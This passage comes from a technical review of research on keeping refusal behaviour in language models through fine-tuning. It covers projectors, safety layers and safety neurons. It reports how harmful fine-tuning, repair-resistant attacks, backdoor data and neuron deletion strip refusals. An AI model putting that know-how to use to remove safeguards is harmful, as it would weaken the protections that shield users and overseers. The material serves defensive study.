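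The alignment directions nevertheless had more effect on behaviour than random ones with the same energy. Ponkshe and colleagues measured maths accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of replies to AdvBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Averaged over the five aligned models, the leading quarter of the alignment directions preserved 29% of the accuracy gain from the maths update and 37% of the harmfulness gain from the harmful update. A random quarter of the singular directions preserved 19% and 17% respectively.

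They conclude that these are simply directions to which the model's behaviour is sensitive, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally. The averages fit the first claim better than the second, because using alignment directions instead of random ones multiplied the surviving accuracy gain by 1.5 and the surviving harmfulness gain by 2.2. The alignment directions may therefore have some link to safety, but the study gives no error bars, and for one model the whole accuracy gain was only seven points.

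### Do safety and usefulness fall in proportion?

The second experiment, described in the first section, mixed maths problems with harmful examples in the training data, so a single update increased both accuracy and harmfulness. Removing more of the alignment directions lowered both, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering improves safety only with a proportional loss of usefulness.

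Their graphs show the results of removing the directions, but the table beside them shows the opposite projection. Its caption labels the projection "parallel", their word for keeping only the part inside the subspace, although the surrounding text is about removal. The caption is correct, because accuracy and harmfulness rise from the aligned model's values towards those of the fully fine-tuned model as the fraction grows, whereas removal would make them fall.

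The table can still test the claim of proportional loss. In Llama-2-7B, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the alignment directions kept, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness was 2.15, so 50% of the task gain and 31% of the harm gain survived. The same calculation for all five aligned models gives these averages:

| Fraction of directions kept | Task gain left, alignment directions | Harm gain left, alignment directions | Task gain left, random singular directions | Harm gain left, random singular directions |
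|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 38% | 39% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 58% | 53% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

With alignment directions, roughly equal shares of the task gain and the harm gain survived. Random directions did at least as well. Half of them kept about as much of the task gain and less of the harm gain, so choosing directions by their role in alignment brought no advantage.

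Results differed widely between the models included in the averages. With half of the alignment directions kept, both Llama models retained 50% of the task gain and 31% of the harm gain, but Qwen-2.5-7B retained 14% and 45%. Its accuracy had risen by only seven points, so each point is 14% of its task gain. For the two smaller Qwen models, the accuracies in the main text and the appendix also differ by up to three points. The table above uses the appendix values, and using those in the main text would raise the 37% in the middle row to 42%.

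In the last row, keeping 99% of the directions should have changed almost nothing, but around 30% of both gains disappeared, even with random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues don't explain this. The cause might be rounding when they added the projected update back to the weights, since the models used a low-precision number format. If so, the other rows also understate how much of the gains would survive an exact projection.

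These results are a problem for Safe LoRA and *CSULoRA*, which treat the part of an update inside the alignment subspace as safe. In this experiment, harmful behaviour survived there about as well as maths ability did. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for Llama-3.1-8B. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a projection in the style of Safe LoRA worked better than shrinking the whole update by a matching amount. When the attacker had trained the update to survive a repair, the projection did no better than shrinking.

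Ponkshe and colleagues checked other explanations for their findings. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, barely changed in the two smaller Qwen models at any setting, so the projections had not simply broken the models. The pattern was the same in a Llama-3.2-1B model trained for safety with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B didn't separate safety from maths ability either.

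### What overlapping subspaces can show

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the leading directions of the weight difference. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing the subspaces that different updates occupy. For two updates, they take the leading output directions that hold a share η of each one's energy and put them in matrices Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns. The overlap is

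‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, that is about 0.1.

If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, in opposite directions, and so overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair with the strongest overlap in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more than they did. Both the maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights, which may explain some of their similarity. It can't explain all of it, because in the models trained only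 on safe answers, the strongest overlap was between the maths update and the safety update.

The results for activations were similar. Ponkshe and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful or toxic text. They recorded the hidden state of the last generated token at every layer and compared the leading directions for each dataset. The directions for harmful prompts overlapped with those for maths prompts more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions for the two harmful datasets overlapped with each other.

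A model may still be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when their leading directions overlap. Suppose that, in two dimensions, harmful activations lie near (5, 1) and harmless ones near (5, −1). Their leading directions have an overlap of 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Most of the overlap comes from the average that both groups share. Ponkshe and colleagues don't mention subtracting the average, so a shared average could account for part of their result too.

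They accept that moving a model's activations along a single direction can switch refusal on or off, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable set of directions encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting what the model has learned. Protecting directions during fine-tuning may not require that stronger claim to be true.

### Why GuardSpace loses so little task accuracy

GuardSpace's projector prevented most of the increase in harmfulness but little of the gain in task accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without the projector, using the same initial adapter and the same mixture of maths and harmful examples. Before training, accuracy was 13.8% and the harmful score was 2.4%. Training without the projector raised them to 28.6% and 52.0%. Training with it raised them to 28.0% and 3.6%, which is 96% of the accuracy gain but only 2% of the increase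 in harmful score. When the adapter started from zero, as in ordinary LoRA, adding the projector lowered the harmful score from 56.0% to 5.2% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.2%.

One likely reason is that the two methods apply the projection at different times. Ponkshe and colleagues projected a finished update, so any maths ability that relied on the removed directions was lost. GuardSpace applies its projector throughout training, so the model may still learn the task in another way.

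In the three-input layer from the first section, the task prompt (1, 0, 2) needed an output increase of 8, but projecting the finished update left only 6.8. If training continues with the projector in place, it can reach the update (1.10, −0.83, 3.45), which gives the full increase of 8 and still doesn't change the outputs on the recorded harmful prompts, (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0).

The update must be longer when less of the task's input lies outside the protected subspace. For the prompt (1, 0, 2), the smallest update that produces the required increase is only 4% longer than it would be without the projector. A task prompt at (3, 4, 1) lies almost entirely along the protected direction, so the same increase would need an update about five times as long as without the projector. A longer update also has more effect on harmful prompts outside the recording. Overlap between tasks and harmful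 prompts therefore makes learning harder, but prevents it only if the task has no component outside the subspace.

The two subspaces are also derived differently. One comes from the weight difference, which reflects everything that alignment training changed, including much besides refusal. GuardSpace only keeps each layer's response to harmful prompts fixed, so it doesn't matter whether other tasks use the same directions, as long as those tasks can use other directions too.

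Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues collect the inputs for every token of the harmful prompts, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared hidden states at only the last generated token. The overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found therefore doesn't measure how much of a task's input lies inside GuardSpace's subspace. The share could be larger, since most tokens in a harmful request are ordinary words.

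Both sets of results can therefore be right. The leading directions of a weight difference don't isolate safety, and removing them after training reduces usefulness about as much as it reduces harm. A projector built from harmful-prompt activations can still preserve refusal with little loss of usefulness, by protecting shared directions along with any that are specific to safety. GuardSpace's success is therefore not evidence that a distinct safety subspace exists.

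GuardSpace also lacks the kind of control that makes the other study informative. Zhang and colleagues did not build a projector of the same rank from random directions or ordinary prompts. If such a projector protected refusal equally well, the benefit would come from restricting the update in general, and harmful prompts would not be needed to build the projector.

### Recognising harm takes fewer dimensions than refusing

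The number of dimensions a classifier needs to recognise harmful prompts may be a poor guide to choosing k. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) suggests that this number is small. The study examined why three models refuse less often in languages with little text on the web. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages such as English, but 43.9% in six languages such as Swahili and Khmer.

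For each of the ten widely used languages, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, at a single layer. They took the leading directions of the ten differences and trained a classifier on the activations' coordinates along them. This experiment doesn't protect any dimensions, and its rank is the number of dimensions the classifier can use.

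On the six less-used languages, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was:

| Classifier rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.810 |

The score levels off between ranks 8 and 10, but the experiment could not test higher ranks because ten difference vectors span at most ten dimensions. More importantly, protecting just one dimension achieves 96% of the best score.

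Recognising harm does not guarantee refusal, however. Aziz and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier flagged a prompt. Adding this direction normally encourages refusal, but the models still answered many harmful prompts. The classifier had flagged 68% of these answered prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, 50% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 6% in Gemma-2-9B. For 52% of all harmful prompts in Amharic, Qwen answered even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the direction had been added.

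Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognize harmful prompts, as the first section described. Lee and colleagues found this in six models that almost never refused after training on 100 harmful examples. Classifiers fitted to the original models still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and training run.

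A classifier needs only one direction along which the two groups differ. To refuse, the model must also carry that information through the later layers and turn it into words, and each weight matrix involved may use other directions. A projector of rank 10 could preserve everything the classifier uses and still let fine-tuning change the later steps that produce a refusal. The multilingual result is therefore a poor basis for even a rough estimate of k.

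### How many directions to remove after training

Another approach is to wait until fine-tuning is finished and then remove the part of the update that damaged the model. Lee and colleagues did this without a safety subspace, by deleting the leading directions in the singular value decomposition of the update. The rank to choose is then the number of directions deleted.

After short training of the attention modules on harmful examples, deleting the top two directions of the update restored refusal to between 76% and 100% of harmful prompts in four models. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%. The random directions held less of the update's energy, so the comparison doesn't prove that the top two have a special connection to harm.

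Deleting the top two directions was not enough outside the standard setup. On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting them restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the standard setup, but 74% when training covered all seven modules and 35% when it ran for eight passes over the data instead of three. Lee and colleagues also tried an attack that penalises concentrated updates. The top two directions then held 15% of the update's energy, compared with about 60% in an ordinary update after five passes, and deleting them restored no refusal.

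They then looked for a way to choose the number of directions in advance. In nine settings where the training data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, deleting four directions always restored refusal to between 98% and 100%. Fewer were sometimes enough, and the smallest number that worked changed with the share of harmful data. The two statistics they used to describe the update's spectrum hardly changed, so they could not use either to find that number.

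This is evidence against using an energy cutoff to choose how many directions to delete from an update. If the spectrum stays the same while the required number changes, the cutoff will still select the same number. The experiment doesn't test cutoffs on harmful-prompt activations, which have a different spectrum, so those cutoffs may still work for choosing k.

Deleting more directions than necessary is also risky, because even the smallest successful repair can remove much of what the model gained on the task. With the fewest deletions that restored refusal in each setting, the models kept an average of 98% of the task gain measured by likelihood, the probability they gave to the correct answers, but only 28% of the gain in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their written answers matched the correct ones. Deleting four directions where fewer would restore refusal could leave even less.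 This is a reason to test several repair ranks and to judge the task by the model's written answers, since likelihood alone would have shown almost no loss.

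## Finding the layers that matter for refusal

Besides choosing k, the number of dimensions a projector removes in a layer, the user must decide which layers get a projector. If only a few layers matter for refusal, the others could be trained without one. Researchers have looked for the important layers by comparing how a model represents harmful and harmless prompts at each depth, by strengthening or weakening layers and counting refusals, and by deleting parts of layers and checking whether the model still refuses. These methods often identify different layers in the same model.

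### Comparing prompts layer by layer

A chat model's template puts the same tokens after every prompt, so the last token before the reply doesn't depend on what the user asked. Its vector, called a hidden state, is identical for all prompts when it enters the first layer. Any later difference must come from information that attention has brought over from the prompt.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, use this to find where harmful prompts start to look different. They compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The comparison has three steps:

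1. Draw random pairs of harmless prompts and average their similarity at each layer.
2. Do the same for pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt.
3. Convert the similarities to angles and subtract the angle for harmless pairs from the angle for mixed pairs.

If the average similarity at some layer is 0.95 for harmless pairs and 0.90 for mixed pairs, the angles are about 18.2 and 25.8 degrees, and the gap is 7.6 degrees.

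Li, Yao and colleagues tested four aligned models and found that the gap was close to zero in the lowest layers and opened in the middle of the network. The base models didn't show this pattern, so they conclude that safety training creates it, though they couldn't check this for Phi-3-mini, whose base version is not public. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and also finds a gap that is absent in the lower layers and then widens, in all the aligned models it covers.

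A gap shows that the two groups of prompts differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with safety. Cooking questions and chemistry questions would probably show a gap too. The base models are only a partial control, because a base model hasn't learned to prepare an answer at the end of a chat template and may encode little there about any prompt. Comparing two harmless topics in the aligned model would be a better test.

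The size of the gap at a layer is also weak evidence about that layer. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so a difference that arises at layer 8 can still be visible at layer 20 even if the layers in between don't use it. The layers where the gap grows are more informative.

### Scaling a band of layers

The gap grows gradually, so it locates the band of layers only roughly. To find the band's edges, Li, Yao and colleagues multiply all the weights in it by a factor slightly above 1, which strengthens those layers' contribution, and count refusals.

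They count refusals of harmless requests that contain a dangerous verb. An aligned model already refuses most plainly harmful requests, so its refusal rate on those can't rise much. The refusal rate on borderline requests shifts with much smaller changes to the model.

Starting from the rough band, they extend the upper edge one layer at a time and recount the refusals. If scaling layers 6–10 produced 300 refusals, 6–11 produced 340, 6–12 produced 370 and 6–13 produced 350, the upper edge would be layer 12. They adjust the lower edge in the same way. They attribute the fall after the peak to scaling a layer with little role in safety, which strengthens other behaviour and so dilutes the effect of the safety parameters. As a check, they scale the band by a factor below 1, which makes the model less safe.

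Baek, in seminar slides on the paper, lists the resulting bands:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

The band includes both end layers. Baek's list gives no starting index, and most code numbers layers from 0, so the layer numbers may need to be shifted by one. If the list starts at 1, layers 6–12 are layers 5–11 in the code. Protecting layers 5–12 would cover both possibilities with one extra layer.

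Li, Yao and colleagues use the bands to decide which layers to freeze during fine-tuning, but the bands may not be reliable. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried the procedure on the same four models, with 100 prompts for the first stage and 731 for the scaling, and could not identify a band in any of them. The choice of prompts may partly explain this, since Baek describes the original set of 721 as proprietary. Other work has also found the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, so the bands' edges are probably less reliable than the gap itself. It would be safer to treat the published bands as a starting point and rerun the scaling on one's own model.

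### Scaling one layer at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scale single layers instead of a band of layers. Their method, LARF, searches harmless-looking training data for examples that would weaken refusal, and needs one layer with hidden states useful for that search.

For each layer l, they multiply the weights by 1 + α and count the refusals, c⁺, then multiply the original weights by 1 − α and count again, c⁻. The layer's sensitivity score is

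sₗ = max over α of (c⁺ − c⁻)/α,

with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a layer gives 70 and 40 refusals at α = 0.1, and 85 and 35 at α = 0.2. The two ratios are 300 and 250, so the score is 300. LARF picks the layer with the highest score.

An uncensored model wrote the test set of 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "how to kill time". The model under test generates 32 tokens for each instruction at temperature zero, so the output doesn't vary between runs. A program then searches the output for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "Sorry".

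The scaling applies to all seven weight matrices in the layer, so it disturbs the layer more than α suggests. In attention, the value and output matrices act one after the other, so a 10% increase in both raises the output by 21%. The same increase in the three MLP matrices can raise the MLP's output by about 33%. At α = 0.2, these increases become 44% and 73%. This may be why Li, Li and colleagues saw erratic behaviour in many layers when they raised α above 0.2.

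The most sensitive layer was 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 25 in Qwen2, 16 in Mistral-v0.2 and 21 in Phi-3-mini. Layers are numbered from zero, so the last of Llama 3's 32 layers is 31. Scores ranged from 140 for Mistral to 370 for Llama 3. A score of 370 is a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2. At α = 0.1, one refusal changes the score by 10, so a different set of prompts could easily reverse the order of two layers with similar scores.

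Li, Li and colleagues started the scan at layer 11, citing Li, Yao and colleagues for the claim that earlier layers lack "safety awareness". But the published band for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is layers 6–12, so the scan left out most of it. Layer 13 is the most sensitive of layers 11 to 31, though an earlier layer, such as layer 8, might have scored higher.

Testing every layer would have taken little compute. The scan of Llama 3 covered 21 layers, with two values of α and two directions for each, and required 9,240 short replies. The other 11 layers would have added 4,840.

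In Phi-3-mini the disagreement is harder to explain away. The scan covered the whole published band of 11–15 and still picked layer 21.

Li, Li and colleagues checked their choice of layer by ranking the Alpaca data with each layer from 11 to 31, then training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous in each case. Training on the examples selected using layer 13 weakened refusal the most. This supports using layer 13 to screen data, but it doesn't show that protecting layer 13 during fine-tuning would preserve refusal, because the layer that is useful for identifying dangerous examples may not be the one where training does its harm.

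Both scaling methods also use harmless requests in place of harmful ones. A layer that makes the model more likely to begin any reply with "I cannot" would get a high score even if it did nothing to help detect harm.

### Separating safe and unsafe replies with sparse autoencoders

A hidden state mixes many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The autoencoders available for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features per layer, compared with 2,304 numbers in the hidden state.

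Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use these features to find where safe and unsafe behaviour separate. They record the features on examples with safe and unsafe responses, average each feature's activation within the two groups, and select the features with the largest differences. To compare depths, they plot the activations along the directions in which they vary most. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers:

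| Layers | Separation between safe and unsafe examples |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Minimal |
| 7–14 | Emerging |
| 15–23 | Nearly complete |
| 24–25 | Weaker again |

This separation appears in later layers than the bands above would suggest, but Li, Yao and colleagues compared hidden states before the model had written anything, whereas these examples include the responses. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ in wording as well as in safety, and the features may reflect both. The plots can also fail to show a real difference if it lies along a direction with little variation, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

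Wang and colleagues then tested which layers were useful for safety training. Each feature has a matching direction in the hidden state. For each chosen layer, they combined the directions of the selected features into a safety subspace and used it as the starting value of the adapter matrix B. They trained the base model mainly on 11,532 examples of safe behaviour. A judge model scored replies to held-out prompts from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe.

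| Layers used | Safe replies | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% | 1.27 |
| 15 | 95.4% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 1.21 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 1.17 |
| All 26 | 92.4% | 1.38 |

Ordinary LoRA reached 87.6%. Using all 26 layers did worse than using four, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because layers without safety-relevant information add noise to the subspace.

The differences between the other rows are small. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 prompts; if so, the four-layer combination produced three more safe replies than layer 20 alone. Layer 5 produced as many safe replies as layer 15, although the plots showed hardly any separation at layer 5 and nearly complete separation at layer 15. A layer's separation of the two groups was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

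This experiment trained safety into a base model that gave safe replies to only 52.8% of the prompts. It did not fine-tune a safe model on another task, so it didn't test whether protecting these layers preserves refusal. The result for all 26 layers also may not apply to projectors, because a noisy starting point can send training in a poor direction, while a projector in an unimportant layer only blocks some of the update. That may reduce task accuracy, but there is no obvious reason for it to weaken refusal.

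### Removing safety neurons

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for safety neurons, where a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix. They measure a neuron's importance for a prompt by how far the layer's output moves when they set the neuron to zero. A safety neuron is one that is important for every harmful prompt in their collection.

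Under their formula, a neuron is important if this distance exceeds a threshold. Li, Su and colleagues describe the published code as instead taking the highest-scoring neurons in each matrix, with 1,000 from each query, key and value matrix and 2,000 from each MLP up and down projection. Anyone repeating the method has to choose between the two rules.

Deleting about 0.5% of neurons was enough to remove most refusals. The average attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts changed as follows:

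| Model | Original | Random neurons deleted | Safety neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell by at most three points, so the high attack success rate is unlikely to be due to the model producing only nonsense, which would also raise the rate.

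Zhao, Zhang and colleagues deleted the safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first layer. Refusal had almost completely broken down after the first 10 layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, and after the first 16 in Llama-3. When they started from the last layer instead, refusal persisted until they had deleted nearly all the safety neurons. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together.

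The deletions from the back seem to contradict a band in the middle of the network, but the deletions from the front fit either view because they remove some or all of the band. In Llama-3, the first 16 layers are layers 0–15, which include the whole band of 6–12. In Llama-2, the first 10 include layers 6–9 of the band 6–14. If only the band mattered, deleting layers from the back should make refusal fail once the whole band was gone, even with the earliest layers intact.

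However, the definition of a safety neuron may favour early layers. Early layers respond largely to individual words and grammar, which many prompts share, so the same neurons could be important for every harmful prompt. Later layers may use different neurons for a question about weapons and a question about fraud, and a neuron that matters for only one of them would not count as a safety neuron. Early layers may also be more fragile in general. Deleting the same number of random neurons from only the first 10 layers would test this.

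Li, Su and colleagues tested whether the method finds the same neurons with different data. They built ten sets of harmful prompts, ran the search on each, and divided the number of neurons found every time by the number found at least once, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The ratio was between 0.48 and 0.62 across the four models. When they removed neurons that the same search also found on harmless instructions, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19.

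These scores understate how much the searches agree, because a neuron counts as shared only if all ten searches find it. If each search found a random 95% of a fixed core of safety neurons and nothing else, the expected score would be about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. At 83%, it would be about 0.16. The low scores therefore don't rule out a stable core, but a user who runs the search once shouldn't trust every neuron in the result. The large drop in the score after the removal also suggests that many of the shared neurons were general-purpose.

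### Why the answers differ for one model

Several models appear in more than one of these studies:

| Model | Band from prompt comparison and scaling | Most sensitive single layer, from 11 up | Front layers whose deletion broke refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 13 | First 16 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | – | First 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 21 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | – | 16 | First 10 |

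Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts, the layers tested and how the layers are numbered. But the methods would give different results even without these differences, because they measure different things. Comparing prompts measures where information about harm is detectable, scaling measures how easily a change in a layer shifts the model between refusing and answering, and deletion measures whether the model can refuse without a component.

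In a toy model with three layers, layer 1 adds a signal of 1 to the hidden state when a prompt looks dangerous. Layer 2 adds a signal of 10 if layer 1's signal is above 0.5. Layer 3 adds a push of 5 towards refusal if layer 2's signal is above 4. The model refuses when this push is stronger than the pull towards a helpful answer. For harmless requests with alarming words, the pull is between 4.6 and 5.4.

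| Layer | Difference it adds between dangerous-looking and other prompts | Effect of scaling it by 10% up or down | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Refusals stop |
| 2 | 10 | None | Refusals stop |
| 3 | 5 | Push varies from 4.5 to 5.5, so all borderline replies change | Refusals stop |

Comparing prompts points to layer 2, where the gap grows most, while scaling points to layer 3. Deleting layers shows that all three are necessary, and a sweep from the front breaks refusal at layer 1. These results are all correct, but none identifies a single place where safety is stored.

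The toy model doesn't reproduce the sweep from the back, because deleting layer 3 alone would stop all refusals. In real models, the neurons that turn a danger signal into the words of a refusal may also have other functions, or may differ from one harmful prompt to another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' definition of safety neurons would exclude the ones that differ between prompts, so deleting the safety neurons in later layers could leave that step intact.

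Projectors are most relevant to layers that fine-tuning would change in a way that weakens refusal. Scaling comes closest to identifying these layers because it changes weights slightly, as fine-tuning does. But it multiplies every weight in a layer by the same factor, while training changes each weight differently. A layer could be essential for refusal and still need no projector because the new task hardly alters it. Layers below a published band could need one even if they play no part in recognising harm, because any change in their output alters the band's input.

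## Whether protecting only some layers is enough

Protecting a band of layers and training the rest freely would require fewer projectors and restrict learning of the new task less. But the guarantee from the first section, that projected updates don't change how the model processes the recorded harmful prompts, holds only if every trained layer is protected.

### How one open layer breaks the guarantee

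The guarantee passes from layer to layer because each layer's unchanged output is the next layer's input. The token embeddings must stay fixed during fine-tuning, since they are the first layer's input. Steps without trained weights, such as normalisation, don't break the guarantee because they give the same output for the same input.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) gives this as a lemma for networks of any depth, provided that every layer's update lies in the null space of the old inputs at every training step. *KUDA* (2026), a method for making language models unlearn selected knowledge, relies on the same argument to protect the model's other abilities.

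A three-layer network shows what happens when one layer is left out. Its hidden states have two numbers. Layers 1 and 2 start by passing their input on unchanged, and layer 3 has weights W₃ = (4, −1) and outputs a refusal score. The model refuses if the score is above 2. The recorded harmful prompt is (1, 0), which reaches layer 3 unchanged and scores 4. Each layer therefore protects the direction (1, 0), so each projector sets the first column of its layer's update to zero. Suppose that training produces the updates

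D₁ = [0, 1; 1, 0], D₂ = [−0.5, −0.5; 0.5, 0], D₃ = (−3, −1).

With all three projectors in place, the score stays at 4. Without the projector in layer 1, that layer's output becomes (1, 1). Layer 2's projector does not constrain the update along the second coordinate, because that coordinate was zero in every recorded input. The projected update therefore turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). In layer 3, the original weights give 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the projected update subtracts another 1, so the final score is 0 and the model no longer refuses.

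The table also shows the score if the protected layers are frozen, meaning that they keep their original weights:

| Protected layers | Open layer | Score with projectors | Score with frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | None | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An unprotected early layer does more damage when the later layers have projectors than when they are frozen, because the later layers' updates can act on the altered input. An unprotected last layer can remove refusal by itself, however well the earlier layers are protected. Real training would find different updates in each case, so the mechanism applies to a real model but the sizes of the changes do not.

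Even with full coverage, the guarantee may not extend to the whole reply. Zhang and colleagues build GuardSpace's projectors from activations recorded on harmful prompts alone. With exact projectors, the fine-tuned model gives the same probabilities as before for the first token of its reply. Later tokens could differ because they also depend on the activations of earlier reply tokens, which were not recorded. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the reply by recording activations on harmful prompts together with refusals.

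Leakage can also build up through the layers. Suppose each layer adds an error of size ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most g. After L layers, the total error is at most

ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᴸ⁻¹).

For 32 layers, this is 32ε if g = 1 and about 75ε if g = 1.05. A tolerance that looks harmless in one layer may therefore be too loose for the whole model.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* describes a similar build-up over successive tasks. An approximate null space lets some interference through, which distorts the null space estimated for the next task. Someone who fine-tunes a model repeatedly and records new activations each time would therefore be protecting behaviour that has already drifted.

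### Freezing the published safety layers

The argument shows that partial protection has no guarantee, but it could still work well enough in practice. Li, Yao and colleagues propose safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers found by the prompt comparison and scaling in the previous section. These are layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the other 25 layers train as usual.

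Baek lists four kinds of training data in their tests: ordinary data, an "implicit" attack, openly harmful data, and a backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. SPPFT gave a much lower harmful rate than training all the weights, with similar task performance. Li, Yao and colleagues add that it takes less computing because it updates fewer weights.

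Those results don't show that the chosen band is special, because freezing any seven layers restricts training. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers elsewhere. They also tried a different way of choosing which layers to freeze.

### Copying healthy hidden states into a damaged model

Lee and colleagues looked for the depth at which they could recover refusal in their six models that almost never refused after harmful fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original model's, both for the prompt and at each step of the reply. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then processed the replaced states.

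In Llama-3.1-8B trained on 100 harmful examples, replacing the hidden states at layer 12 with the original model's restored refusal to at most 5%. Replacing them at layer 15 restored it to 77–91%, and at layer 18 to 90–93%. These ranges, like the others from this study, cover three training runs. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer where refusal reaches at least half of what the original model's final hidden states restore. After training on 100 harmful examples, this depth averaged between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

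The effect depended on what the copied states represented. On Llama-3.1-8B, states from an unrelated harmless prompt never brought refusal above 10%, while states from a different harmful prompt restored about half of refusal in the middle layers. It is therefore unlikely that just any large disturbance would make the damaged model refuse.

The damaged model's upper layers had also changed during training, yet they could still produce a refusal when given a healthy hidden state. That suggests freezing every layer up to the transition depth, which Lee and colleagues did next. For Llama-3.1-8B, they froze layers 0–17, more than half of the network, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples.

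Refusal still fell from at least 91% before training to 3% or less in all six models. The copying experiment had shown where one training run did its damage, but another run could do the same damage in other layers. Repeating the copying on the partly frozen Llama showed that the transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. This is like the last row of the toy example, where an unprotected layer follows two perfectly protected ones.

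### The published bands against a matched control

Lee and colleagues also tested the four bands that SPPFT freezes, again with 100 harmful examples. They trained all the weights outside the band, as SPPFT does, and for the control they froze a band of equal width higher in the network. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Published band | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Equal band frozen elsewhere |
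|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
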